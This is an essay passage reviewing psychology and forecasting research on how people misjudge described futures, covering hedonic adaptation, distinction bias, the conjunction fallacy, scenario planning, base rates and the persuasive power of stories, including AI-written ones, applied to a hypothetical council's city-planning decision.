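In hemodialysis, a machine filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually three times a week for about three hours. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 patients with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments. Each time, they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients averaged 0.70 and healthy people 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

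After that week, both groups read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their mood would be if they lived that life. The patients' estimates averaged 0.63, almost the same as the 0.61 they gave for a typical week of their own, so the description seems to have been fair. Healthy people's estimates averaged −0.38, meaning they expected to be in a bad mood on average, although the patients were in a good one.

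This is close to a test of the councillor's task, because the readers had a fair description of a life they had never lived, and Riis and colleagues could compare their answers with measurements of that life. The patients made a similar mistake about healthy life. They estimated that their mood would average 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above the healthy group's 0.83.

Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined reported a similar average mood on a questionnaire. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference between patients and healthy people, perhaps up to about 0.3 points by a rough calculation. Even a gap that large would be less than a third of the drop the healthy group predicted, from 0.67 in their own typical week to −0.38.

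Studies of other conditions have found similar results. The Happier Lives Institute reports that healthy people in research by Walsh and Ayton rated their happiness at 6.3 on a nine-point scale, and people with conditions such as diabetes, asthma or epilepsy rated theirs at 5.9. The healthy people had expected a rating of 3.9 for life with such a condition. In another study, kidney patients awaiting a transplant predicted that their quality of life would rise by about 25 points out of 100, but a year after the operation they put the improvement at 15.

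The focusing illusion is an obvious explanation for the error about illness. On this account, someone who reads about dialysis thinks about the machine and the diet, and forgets that a patient also watches television and argues with a brother. If so, thinking about the rest of life should raise the ratings. *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions* (Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2001) tested this in three experiments. Members of the public rated life with paraplegia, a below-the-knee amputation or partial blindness, and considered how the condition would affect many areas of life. Ratings rose significantly in only one of ten versions of the questionnaire, and the rise was small. Riis and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt that focusing explains the error.

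One possible reason for the failure is that a disability, unlike a football result, affects many areas of life. A person who thinks about work, travel, hobbies and family while imagining paraplegia may find a new difficulty in each.

In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) considered another remedy, drawing people's attention to emotional adaptation, which has worked better. Members of the public valued life with paraplegia significantly more highly after an exercise that encouraged them to consider their own ability to adapt to difficult situations. This was true both on a rating scale and when they weighed treating some patients against treating others.

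Knowing someone with a disability may help too. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated that they were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32%. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% for bad moods and 53% for good. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

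These results suggest that a longer page would not help the council much by itself. A page about the ridge could cover work, school, shopping and family life, and remind the reader of a new disruption in each. Asking how people would have adjusted after ten years of living there may help more.

### Harms that do not fade

People do not adapt to everything. Richard Lucas used two large, nationally representative surveys that followed people for an average of seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. According to a review quoted in Bet On It's *Bumps on the Treadmill*, their life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered very little. Among people certified as 100% disabled, it was 1.20 standard deviations lower than before. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults*, a 2025 study, also states that people with disabilities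 are significantly less happy and less satisfied with their lives than people without disabilities.

Lucas could see how satisfied the same people had been beforehand, which gives his method an advantage over comparing patients with healthy people. He also measured satisfaction with life, whereas the main result for dialysis patients concerns mood from moment to moment. A person may be in a fairly good mood most of the time and still judge that their life has got worse. Riis and colleagues themselves point out that people value meaning, achievement and identity as well as mood.

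People can even expect too much adaptation. In two studies by Peeters, Smith and colleagues, people with new disabilities expected to improve significantly in all three areas measured but reported little improvement. An exercise that makes evaluators more optimistic about adaptation could therefore lead them to underrate some harms.

The equal satisfaction of students in California and the Midwest doesn't mean that all places are equally good to live in. Average life satisfaction differs greatly between countries, and students at four large American universities have much in common wherever they study. A plan that changes whether people are safe, employed or free could make a large and lasting difference, so an evaluator may be right to give such a change a lot of weight.

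Discounting every described harm by the same proportion would therefore be a mistake, because it would leave the harms in the same order, and that order may be wrong. The Happier Lives Institute describes research in which people expected others to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, although the reverse is more likely. The institute suggests that a disability often doesn't demand constant attention, whereas a mood disorder is frequently on a person's mind. Evaluators who made this mistake would underrate the plan that broke people's legs compared with the plan that left them depressed, however much they discounted both harms.

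People can also find it harder to adapt to a change that might be undone. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study of people whose bowel surgery left them with an opening in the abdomen. Those who could have the operation reversed were less satisfied with their lives than those who could not, perhaps because people adjust more easily to what they cannot change. If the same holds for cities, a promise that residents may return to the harbour within ten years would make the ridge look better in the description but might make it harder to settle there. The promise could still be worth making, since it lets the council correct a mistake.

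### Seeing both plans together

The councillors read the two pages side by side, but residents will live in only one of the cities. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people who compare options overestimate how much small differences between them will matter afterwards. Comparing options (joint evaluation) makes those differences conspicuous, but people usually experience what they have chosen in a way closer to considering one option alone (separate evaluation).

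Researchers asked 249 students to imagine trying to sell a book of their own poems. One group considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each of the other students considered only one figure.

| Copies sold | All four figures together | One figure alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
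| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all the figures expected to be much happier with 240 sales than with 80. Students who saw only one figure were almost equally pleased with 80, 160 or 240. Both groups thought having no buyers was bad. Hsee and Zhang explain this by distinguishing differences in kind from differences in amount. Without a comparison, people can usually tell whether something is good or bad, but often have little idea how good or bad it is.

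In a second experiment, with 360 students, those who compared the tasks expected to feel better after reading 25 positive words than after reading 10. Students who read just one list felt no better if it was the longer one. Another group only predicted how they would feel after reading a single list, and their predictions resembled the real ratings. The error therefore seems to come from comparing the options, not from having to predict.

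Hsee and Zhang then gave students in China a choice that resembles the council's. The options were writing about a failure in one's life while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or writing about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Some students chose for themselves and others chose for strangers, with instructions to make the strangers as happy as possible. In both groups, 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate. Yet people who received that option without knowing about the other rated their experience at −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 2.41 for those who wrote about a success. The size of the chocolate made no difference to how much they enjoyed the experience.

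Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021). They found the same pattern for the imagined book sales, but the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists the overall result as mixed. The evidence from imagined sales is therefore firmer than the rest. Nobody in these experiments was choosing anything as large or lasting as a city.

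If the effect does carry over, councillors may give too much weight to the difference between 95 square metres for flats on the ridge and 85 for flats behind the walls. Residents who never see the other plan would hardly notice it. Whether they can walk to work or must travel for an hour is closer to a difference in kind, and would matter to them every day. The Happier Lives Institute describes a related error among students about to enter randomly assigned dormitories. They expected their happiness to depend more on the buildings, which varied a lot, than on social life, which varied less, although they said when asked that social life was more important.

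Comparing descriptions can also improve judgement. Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, found that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they evaluate options together or separately, when one feature is hard to judge alone and another is easy. The hard feature may be the more important one. Few people know whether six deaths from flooding per decade is a good figure for a harbour city, so a councillor who reads only the page about the walls may pass over it and base her score on the fish market. If she also reads a page that gives a figure of one, she can see the difference of five deaths per decade. Those lives matter even if the survivors in either city would report the same happiness, so in this case the comparison corrects her judgement.

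Comparison may also make rankings more consistent. In *Compared to what?* (Lacey, Loewenstein and Ubel, 2011), 1,865 people rated diabetes or obesity on a 100-point scale, with or without other conditions for comparison. The comparison helped stabilise the condition's rank but not its score. A stable ranking can still be wrong, since evaluators may all exaggerate the same small difference.

The council could use both methods for different questions. To predict what daily life would be like, it could give each plan to a separate group of evaluators who never see the alternative. To weigh deaths, costs and other figures that mean little alone, it could show evaluators the plans side by side. If people prefer the ridge only when they see both pages, the council should find out which difference led them to prefer it, and whether anyone living there would notice that difference.

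## Judging how likely a detailed future is

A councillor who weighs every feature of the ridge correctly may still be judging a city that will never exist. The tram needs a national grant, and the schools need families to arrive roughly on schedule. She can learn little from the description about how likely either is, and its detail may well mislead her.

### What scenarios are for

Planners have written detailed accounts of the future since the 1950s, when government agencies in the United States and France began using them for policies with effects lasting decades. In this method, called scenario planning, they write several scenarios, which are connected accounts of how the future could come about, and test their plans against each one. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces the method's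 popularity in business to the oil company Shell, which had adopted it in the late 1960s and coped well with the 1973 oil crisis. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of large American companies, reported using it.

Scenario planning is meant to widen the range of futures people consider. A port authority with four scenarios can look for investments that would be useful in most of them and wasteful in none, without predicting which one will happen. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) stresses that scenarios are not forecasts.

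An outcome description resembles a scenario, but it covers only one future and serves as a forecast. Calling it "one plausible future" may not change how people read it, because they don't seem to separate the plausible from the probable very sharply. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) describes an experiment in which some people gave extreme but still probable values, and others gave extreme but still plausible ones. The two groups gave similar values.

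### Ten likely steps

Suppose that the move to the ridge depends on ten things going right. Parliament has to fund it, landowners have to sell, the ground has to bear tall buildings, and so on. Suppose also that each step has a 90% chance of success if all the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that every step succeeds is the product of these conditional chances:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₁₀) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₁₀ | A₁, …, A₉) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

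Each step looks safe, but the ten-step plan will probably fail. Even if every step had a 95% chance of success, the whole plan would have only about a 60% chance. If the sea walls need just three steps, each with a 90% chance, their overall chance is 73%. A councillor who finds the two written plans equally believable would then be overrating the one with more steps.

This calculation works even if the steps are not independent, as long as each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have. If one capable agency runs the whole programme, success in the early steps makes success in the later ones more likely, and their conditional chances may be well above 90%.

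Some details are not steps in the plan and can turn out wrong without making it worse, such as the color of the trams. An evaluator needs to know the chance that the result will be about as good as described, which is usually higher than the chance that every sentence in the description will come true.

### Why detail persuades

Two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. This is the conjunction rule, and people who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the best-known example. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most then ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller".

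Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. For each question, one group estimated the chance of an event, and another estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers).

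| Event in 1983 | Who estimated | Event alone | Added cause | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The USA and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

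The longer version got the higher estimate in every case, and the difference was statistically significant. Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these results, that the forecasters could not have taken the shorter version to mean a suspension of relations without an invasion, because nobody saw both versions.

However, because the experiment used separate groups, people who read only about the flood may not have thought of an earthquake. If so, the longer version reminded its readers of a real danger, and the estimates for the flood alone may have been the less accurate ones. The experiment shows that the two sets of estimates are inconsistent, but not which is further from the truth.

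Forgetting doesn't explain the error as easily when people see both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second. In another version, one man had the heart attack and a different man was over 55. This removed the link between the two facts, and the error rate fell to 29%.

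Tversky and Kahneman suggest that mentioning a cause misleads people because they find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A flood seems quite likely given a big enough earthquake, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. A page about the ridge could have the same effect many times over. The state pays for the tram, so families give up their cars, so the streets have room for trees. Each step makes the next easier to believe, even though adding steps lowers the chance that all of them will happen.

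Tversky and Kahneman were also the first to report that people make the error much less often when they estimate a number of cases instead of a probability. Researchers disagree about why. Counting cases may help people see that one group is part of another, or it may remove an ambiguity, since "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech. Whichever explanation is right, the council can ask how many of 100 cities that started such a move would finish it, instead of asking how likely the move is to succeed.

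Tversky and Kahneman argue that judging probability from a scenario also leads people to overestimate a plan's chance of success. A plan succeeds through a series of steps that are each likely, so a description of it succeeding is convincing. It can fail in hundreds of ways, such as a lawsuit, a recession or a landslide, but each is unlikely enough to seem far-fetched when described alone.

### Imagining an outcome

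Imagining an event may be enough to make people think it more likely, even without a chain of causes leading to it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students were asked before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but explaining it made no further difference.

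The effect was less consistent in a second experiment, in which 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Several other researchers have found that imagining or explaining an event makes it seem more likely. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, for instance, found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them.

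Students predicting an election might have few firm opinions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts in a study lasting almost twenty years, which he described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes one exercise from around the time of a referendum on whether Quebec should leave Canada. Experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 1, as probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes should. They then gave probabilities for many scenarios that were more specific, combining election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bad feeling. These added up to 1.58 on average.

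Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes usually forecast better, but their totals in this exercise reached 2.09. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *Mind Wide Open* that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected, and that the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy.

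Adjusting the probabilities afterwards so that they add up to 100% does not correct the error. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts had to do this, and the foxes still ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs. For example, suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After she pictures several versions of each outcome, her estimates rise to 90% and 60%. Dividing both by 1.5 brings the total back to 100%, but her estimates are now 60% and 40%, so the probability she gives a break-up has doubled.

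Unlike Tetlock's experts, who pictured every outcome, a councillor who reads about the finished ridge pictures only one. She has no equally detailed account of the city running out of money in year twelve. Reading the description will probably raise her estimate for success and lower her estimates for the outcomes nobody described.

### What scenario exercises improve

Supporters of scenario planning have argued that it can make use of this weakness. People are often too sure of their forecasts, and a believable account of a different future may make them less certain. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, describes this as exploiting one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another. In his study, MBA students made forecasts on business questions of their own choosing and gave a range around each to show how far off it might be. They widened their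 ranges after working with scenarios.

Schoemaker measured confidence without a control group. Kuhn and Sniezek included one in a 1996 experiment and got the opposite result. Psychology students forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who had not.

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) ran an experiment on how 252 graduate management students make choices. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves.

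Phadnis and colleagues studied people much more like the council's advisers. They ran day-long workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency, where shippers, hauliers and public planners judged real investments in roads, railways and ports over a thirty-year horizon. In the first two workshops, experts recommended for or against each investment and stated their confidence. They did this three times, before seeing any scenario, after spending a morning on one, and after hearing about all of them.

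Most of the judgements changed, but overall confidence did not. At the port, it averaged 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 at the end. The scenario an expert had worked on affected the direction of the changes. Where the expert's group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 39 of the 62 changed judgements became more favourable. Where the group had found it wasteful, 48 of 70 became less favourable. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the average.

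This should worry anyone who plans to give evaluators a single page. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so some experts seem to have changed their advice about the next thirty years because of the brochure they received. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, and some experts may just have been standing by a recent vote.

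In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 types of infrastructure. The share of choices for the least flexible option, carrying out specific projects, fell from 65% before the exercise to 50% afterwards, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. For the harbour city, a more flexible choice could mean approving one district of the ridge at a time. None of the three workshops had a control group, so some of the effects might have come simply from spending a day talking to colleagues. Phadnis and colleagues measured recommendations and confidence, but not whether the investments turned out well.

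Goodwin and colleagues did measure accuracy, in a small experiment on forecasts of demand for phones and tablets. Their 68 business students saw 20 weeks of past sales for each of six products. Some students also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario. The researchers had generated the sales figures by adding random variation to 125 units, so the right forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed by 16.9 units on average. Those who read mild scenarios missed by 24.3, and those who read strong ones missed by 23.4. Students with scenarios were just as overconfident as students without them. Standard forecasting software missed by 10.7.

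The students seem to have paid attention to whichever scenario agreed with the latest sales figure and discounted the other. After a good week, they found the optimistic scenario believable, even though the good week was due to chance. The scenarios contained no real information about future sales, so the study doesn't test how well scenarios can work at their best. But it does show that giving people both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario doesn't guarantee a balanced judgement. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* found a related problem in two experiments, on product demand and a stock market index. People who forecast what would follow from one scenario gave more extreme answers if they had also seen its opposite.

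The best evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to no training or to a course of about 45 minutes in either scenarios or probability. They measured accuracy with Brier scores, which add up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the actual result. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

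In the first year, scenario training produced more accurate forecasts than no training, and probability training did better still. For people working alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training (lower is better). These gains are modest but useful, given that the training took 45 minutes.

Tetlock was one of the researchers. The scenario course may have had a better result than his earlier exercise because, besides teaching people to think of more possible futures, it warned them against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1.

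### Forecasts that reached their date

The tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, far short of thirty years. Few long-range forecasts have ever been properly checked. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the subject and found that old forecasts are often too vague to score, and that even a precise one can be impossible to check if nobody still collects the relevant figures when it falls due.

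*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed a rare set of long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that national borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

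*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later discussion of the same forecasts, reports the results as AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Forecasts about borders were less accurate, with scores of 0.86 at five years ahead, the easiest task, and no score below 0.75.

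These are impressive figures for forecasts made 25 years ahead, but they measure only relative accuracy. If a forecaster ranked every country correctly but gave each one twice the right probability, the AUC would still be perfect. The ranking may not have been very difficult either, because the researchers deliberately chose things that seldom change, and most people would think Iran more likely than Iceland to become a nuclear power. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* attributes the high scores to a mixture of easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

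The experts in Tetlock's 2005 book faced harder questions and, by Collins's account, did much worse. They barely beat a rule that gave all three possible answers an equal chance, and they did worse than simple formulas that extrapolated from the recent past, though they did far better than undergraduates. Neither study involved anything like a thirty-year building programme, so the council can't assume that its own success rate would match either one.

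Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. This may help people judge when to trust a distant forecast, though the evidence is weak because it covers only two topics. The council could check whether its engineers predict next year's construction delays better than other people do. If they don't, the council has little reason to trust their dates for year thirty.

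More discussion may not settle disagreements about the distant future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) to discuss threats to humanity's survival. The two groups had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much.

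Using an AI forecaster would not remove the shortage of long-range evidence. Today's language models have not existed long enough for anyone to score their thirty-year forecasts. Testing them on questions from 1988 is also difficult, because they have learned from texts that reveal the answers. They can build a track record on questions that close within months, but the council would have to judge how well that record predicts their accuracy over thirty years.

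### Counting past projects

Someone judging whether the move will succeed can start by setting its details aside and looking at how similar projects turned out. Forecasters call these past cases a reference class, and the share that succeeded is the base rate. Phadnis and colleagues cite Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's argument that managers go wrong by basing forecasts on plans and scenarios of success instead of past results.

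Suppose the council finds 40 towns that began to relocate, and 14 of them finished more or less as planned. The base rate is 14/40, or 35%. The project's own engineers, working from the details of the plan, put its chances at 80%. One way to combine the two figures is to start from the base rate *b* and move part of the way towards the engineers' estimate *q*:

p = b + w(q − b)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and should depend on how well such engineers have previously told good projects from bad ones. With a weight of 0.25, the answer is 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.45, or about 46%.

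This corrects optimism because the 26 towns that failed did so for many reasons, including some that nobody had listed in advance, whereas the ten-step calculation covers only the steps that somebody thought of. Gilbert's speed daters benefited from another woman's rating for a similar reason, since the rating reflected parts of the evening that a profile left out.

Counting similar projects can also go wrong. Relocated towns, large railways and thirty-year public programmes are all reasonable comparisons for the ridge, and each might give a different base rate. Abandoned projects leave fewer records than finished ones, which makes success look more common than it was. An AI system may also propose a plan with no close precedent. The council should at least choose the comparison before it reads the plan, so that nobody can pick the one that makes the plan look best.

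Probability training in the tournament encouraged people to use reference classes, and its success is promising. But it also taught them to average several estimates and watch for overconfidence, so the gain did not come from reference classes alone. The tournament did not test the use of reference classes on building projects.

A supervisor should not judge how likely an outcome is from its description alone. The council can have other people estimate the likelihood from the list of steps and the record of past projects, without seeing the description. Evaluators can then score each outcome on the assumption that it happens. They will need descriptions of the main ways each plan could fail as well as of its success. The descriptions of failure also give a councillor who doubts the tram's opening date a place to record that doubt.

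The order of the plans can change as a result. Suppose evaluators give the finished ridge 70 points and the finished walls 60. They give 30 points to a city stranded halfway through the move, and 40 to one with half-built walls. If the move has a 46% chance of success and the walls 80%, the expected scores are

ridge: 0.46 × 70 + 0.54 × 30 ≈ 48

walls: 0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 56

The walls score 8 points higher than the ridge, although evaluators who read only the two pages about success would have scored the ridge 10 points higher.

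## Being persuaded by absorption in a story

Even when other people have estimated the move's chances, a councillor still has to score life on the ridge, and her score may depend on how the description is written. One description might list facts about the finished city, while another might tell the story of a resident's day. A reader can become so absorbed in the story that she stops asking whether she agrees with it.

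Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define it as absorption that combines attention, mental imagery and feeling. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room. She may also temporarily forget things she knows that contradict the story.

### Absorption, vividness and argument

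Vivid images help absorb a reader in a story, but absorption also requires attention and feeling. A photograph of a flooded kitchen, for example, is vivid but has no characters to follow or ending to wait for.

Absorption also differs from being convinced by an argument. Someone reading an argument compares the reasons with what she already knows. A story may never state its conclusion, which leaves her with nothing obvious to dispute. If an old man takes the tram to the marsh every evening to look at the water, a reader may come to feel that the move was cruel, though the story never states this.

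A story also doesn't have to seem likely to absorb people. Linked details can make a future seem more probable, as the forecasts about floods and earthquakes showed, but people also become absorbed in stories about dragons. Still, people do tend to find a story more likely when it absorbs them. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* reports that among 152 students who read about a gay man's return to his college fraternity, those who were more absorbed also found the story more realistic, though either could have caused the other.

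In Green and Brock's account of how stories persuade, the story takes up so much of the reader's attention that she has less to spare for her own knowledge and opinions. She therefore raises fewer objections, and she may not want to interrupt a story she is enjoying. She also grows fond of the characters, so their experiences and beliefs matter more to her. The events may start to resemble things she has lived through, and direct experience strongly shapes attitudes. Her beliefs then move towards those the story implies. How readily this happens depends on the reader, the text and the situation (reviewed in Green and Appel, 2024).

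### A murder and its false notes

Green and Brock's first three experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a story they adapted from a true account. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Students read it and then answered questions on subjects it touched on but didn't discuss, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised. They also rated 15 statements about how absorbed they had been, including one about whether their minds had wandered.

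With the three experiments combined, the more absorbed half of the students gave answers that were, on every topic, closer to what the story implied. The differences were mostly small, and none was statistically significant in all three experiments. They could have arisen because people who already saw the world as violent found the story more absorbing. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had measured five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption.

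In the second experiment, 69 students went back over the story and circled anything that seemed false to them. The more absorbed half circled 4.13 passages on average, and the others 10.52. This fits the idea that absorption weakens criticism, but readers who keep noticing such passages will also find it hard to stay absorbed. Because the story came from a true account, many of the circled passages may not have been mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that absorbed readers miss real ones.

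The fourth experiment varied how absorbed readers were. About 165 students read a story in which a boy and his dog, starving on an ice floe, each resist killing the other until a pilot rescues them. Some read it as they would for pleasure, while others looked for words too hard for a fourth-grade pupil. On a seven-point index of beliefs about matters such as loyalty and friendship, those who read normally averaged 4.86 and those who looked for hard words averaged 4.65. People who had not read the story averaged 4.50, so looking for hard words removed more than half of the story's effect.

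This is the best evidence in the paper that absorption causes beliefs to change, but it is not very strong. The participants who hunted for words remembered slightly less of the story, and when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer significant (p = .10). Instructions had also failed to change absorption reliably in the two previous experiments. Some students who were supposed to look for hard words in the murder story said they got caught up in it and forgot.

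Green and Brock told some readers that the murder story was a newspaper report and others that it was magazine fiction. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. The label did not affect absorption and had little effect on beliefs, though a few answers differed among students who remembered it. About a third of the students in that experiment were wrong afterwards about how the story had been labelled. Students who read the story about the dog had to mark whether it was fact or fiction before they began, and the label still made no difference. A heading such as "one possible future, for illustration only" may therefore do little to stop a councillor from being persuaded by a story about the ridge.

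### How far stories move people

*The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) pooled 132 results from 76 articles. The table gives the average correlation between how absorbed people were in a story and how they responded.

| Response to the story | Correlation with absorption |
|---|---|
| Feelings in line with the story | 0.57 |
| Attitudes in line with the story | 0.44 |
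| Intentions in line with the story | 0.31 |
| Beliefs in line with the story | 0.26 |
| Critical thoughts | −0.20 |

These figures compare more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones, so they do not measure the effect of reading the story. The largest figure also partly reflects overlap between the measures, because Green and Brock's scale includes a statement about being affected emotionally. Van Laer and colleagues warn that measuring everything on one questionnaire can inflate correlations, and they had too little data to examine behaviour. The weak correlation with critical thoughts suggests that stories persuade only partly by reducing objections.

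Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, looked instead at the effect of encountering a story at all. The correlation was 0.17 for beliefs, across 37 studies, and 0.19 for attitudes, across 40. For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* corresponds to a difference in standard deviations of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations between readers and non-readers. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the story more than a randomly chosen non-reader does, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. Braddock and Dillard also found a correlation of 0.23 for behaviour, but from only five studies. Their results on whether it matters that a story is fictional were mixed, which is a reason for some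 caution about Green and Brock's finding.

Written stories may be weaker than these averages suggest. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 people, found an overall correlation of only 0.063, or about 54% by the same calculation. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Another meta-analysis on health, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, links statistics to changes in beliefs and attitudes, and stories to changes in intentions. A vote for the ridge is arguably closer to an intention than to a belief, so a story might affect a councillor's vote more than their beliefs.

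The effect of a story may also grow after people finish it. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007), 81 people read either a story that included false claims about the real world or a control story. The false claims influenced readers' beliefs immediately, and did so more strongly in a group tested two weeks later. Readers tested just after the story were less certain of their beliefs than usual, but those tested two weeks later were not.

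If this is right, a councillor who reads a story two weeks before the vote could be more affected by it than one who reads it on the morning of the vote. But Appel and Richter's study had few participants, and different people took the early and late tests, so the apparent growth could be due to chance. Van Laer and colleagues also thought the lasting effects needed more research.

### Stories written by AI

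AI systems can also persuade people by debating with them, but in a debate the person is given reasons and can respond to them. Evidence about how well a chatbot's arguments persuade people is therefore of little use for judging how well its stories do.

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, ran three experiments comparing stories by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with human-written stories from earlier research. The AI stories were often as absorbing and persuasive as the human ones, and readers generally argued less against the AI stories. But when people believed that an AI had written a story, they rated it poorly even if the author was human, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024).

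In *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025), 100 German students and ChatGPT each wrote short stories from the same 100 prompts. Then 380 people each read one story without knowing that AI might be involved. Readers found the AI stories slightly less absorbing (4.65 against 4.90 on a seven-point scale) but enjoyed them just as much. The gap seemed to come from personal pronouns such as "I" and "my", which made up 2.81% of the students' text and 0.21% of ChatGPT's. The experiment used GPT-3.5, a much older model than those available now, and asking for a first-person account might close the gap anyway.

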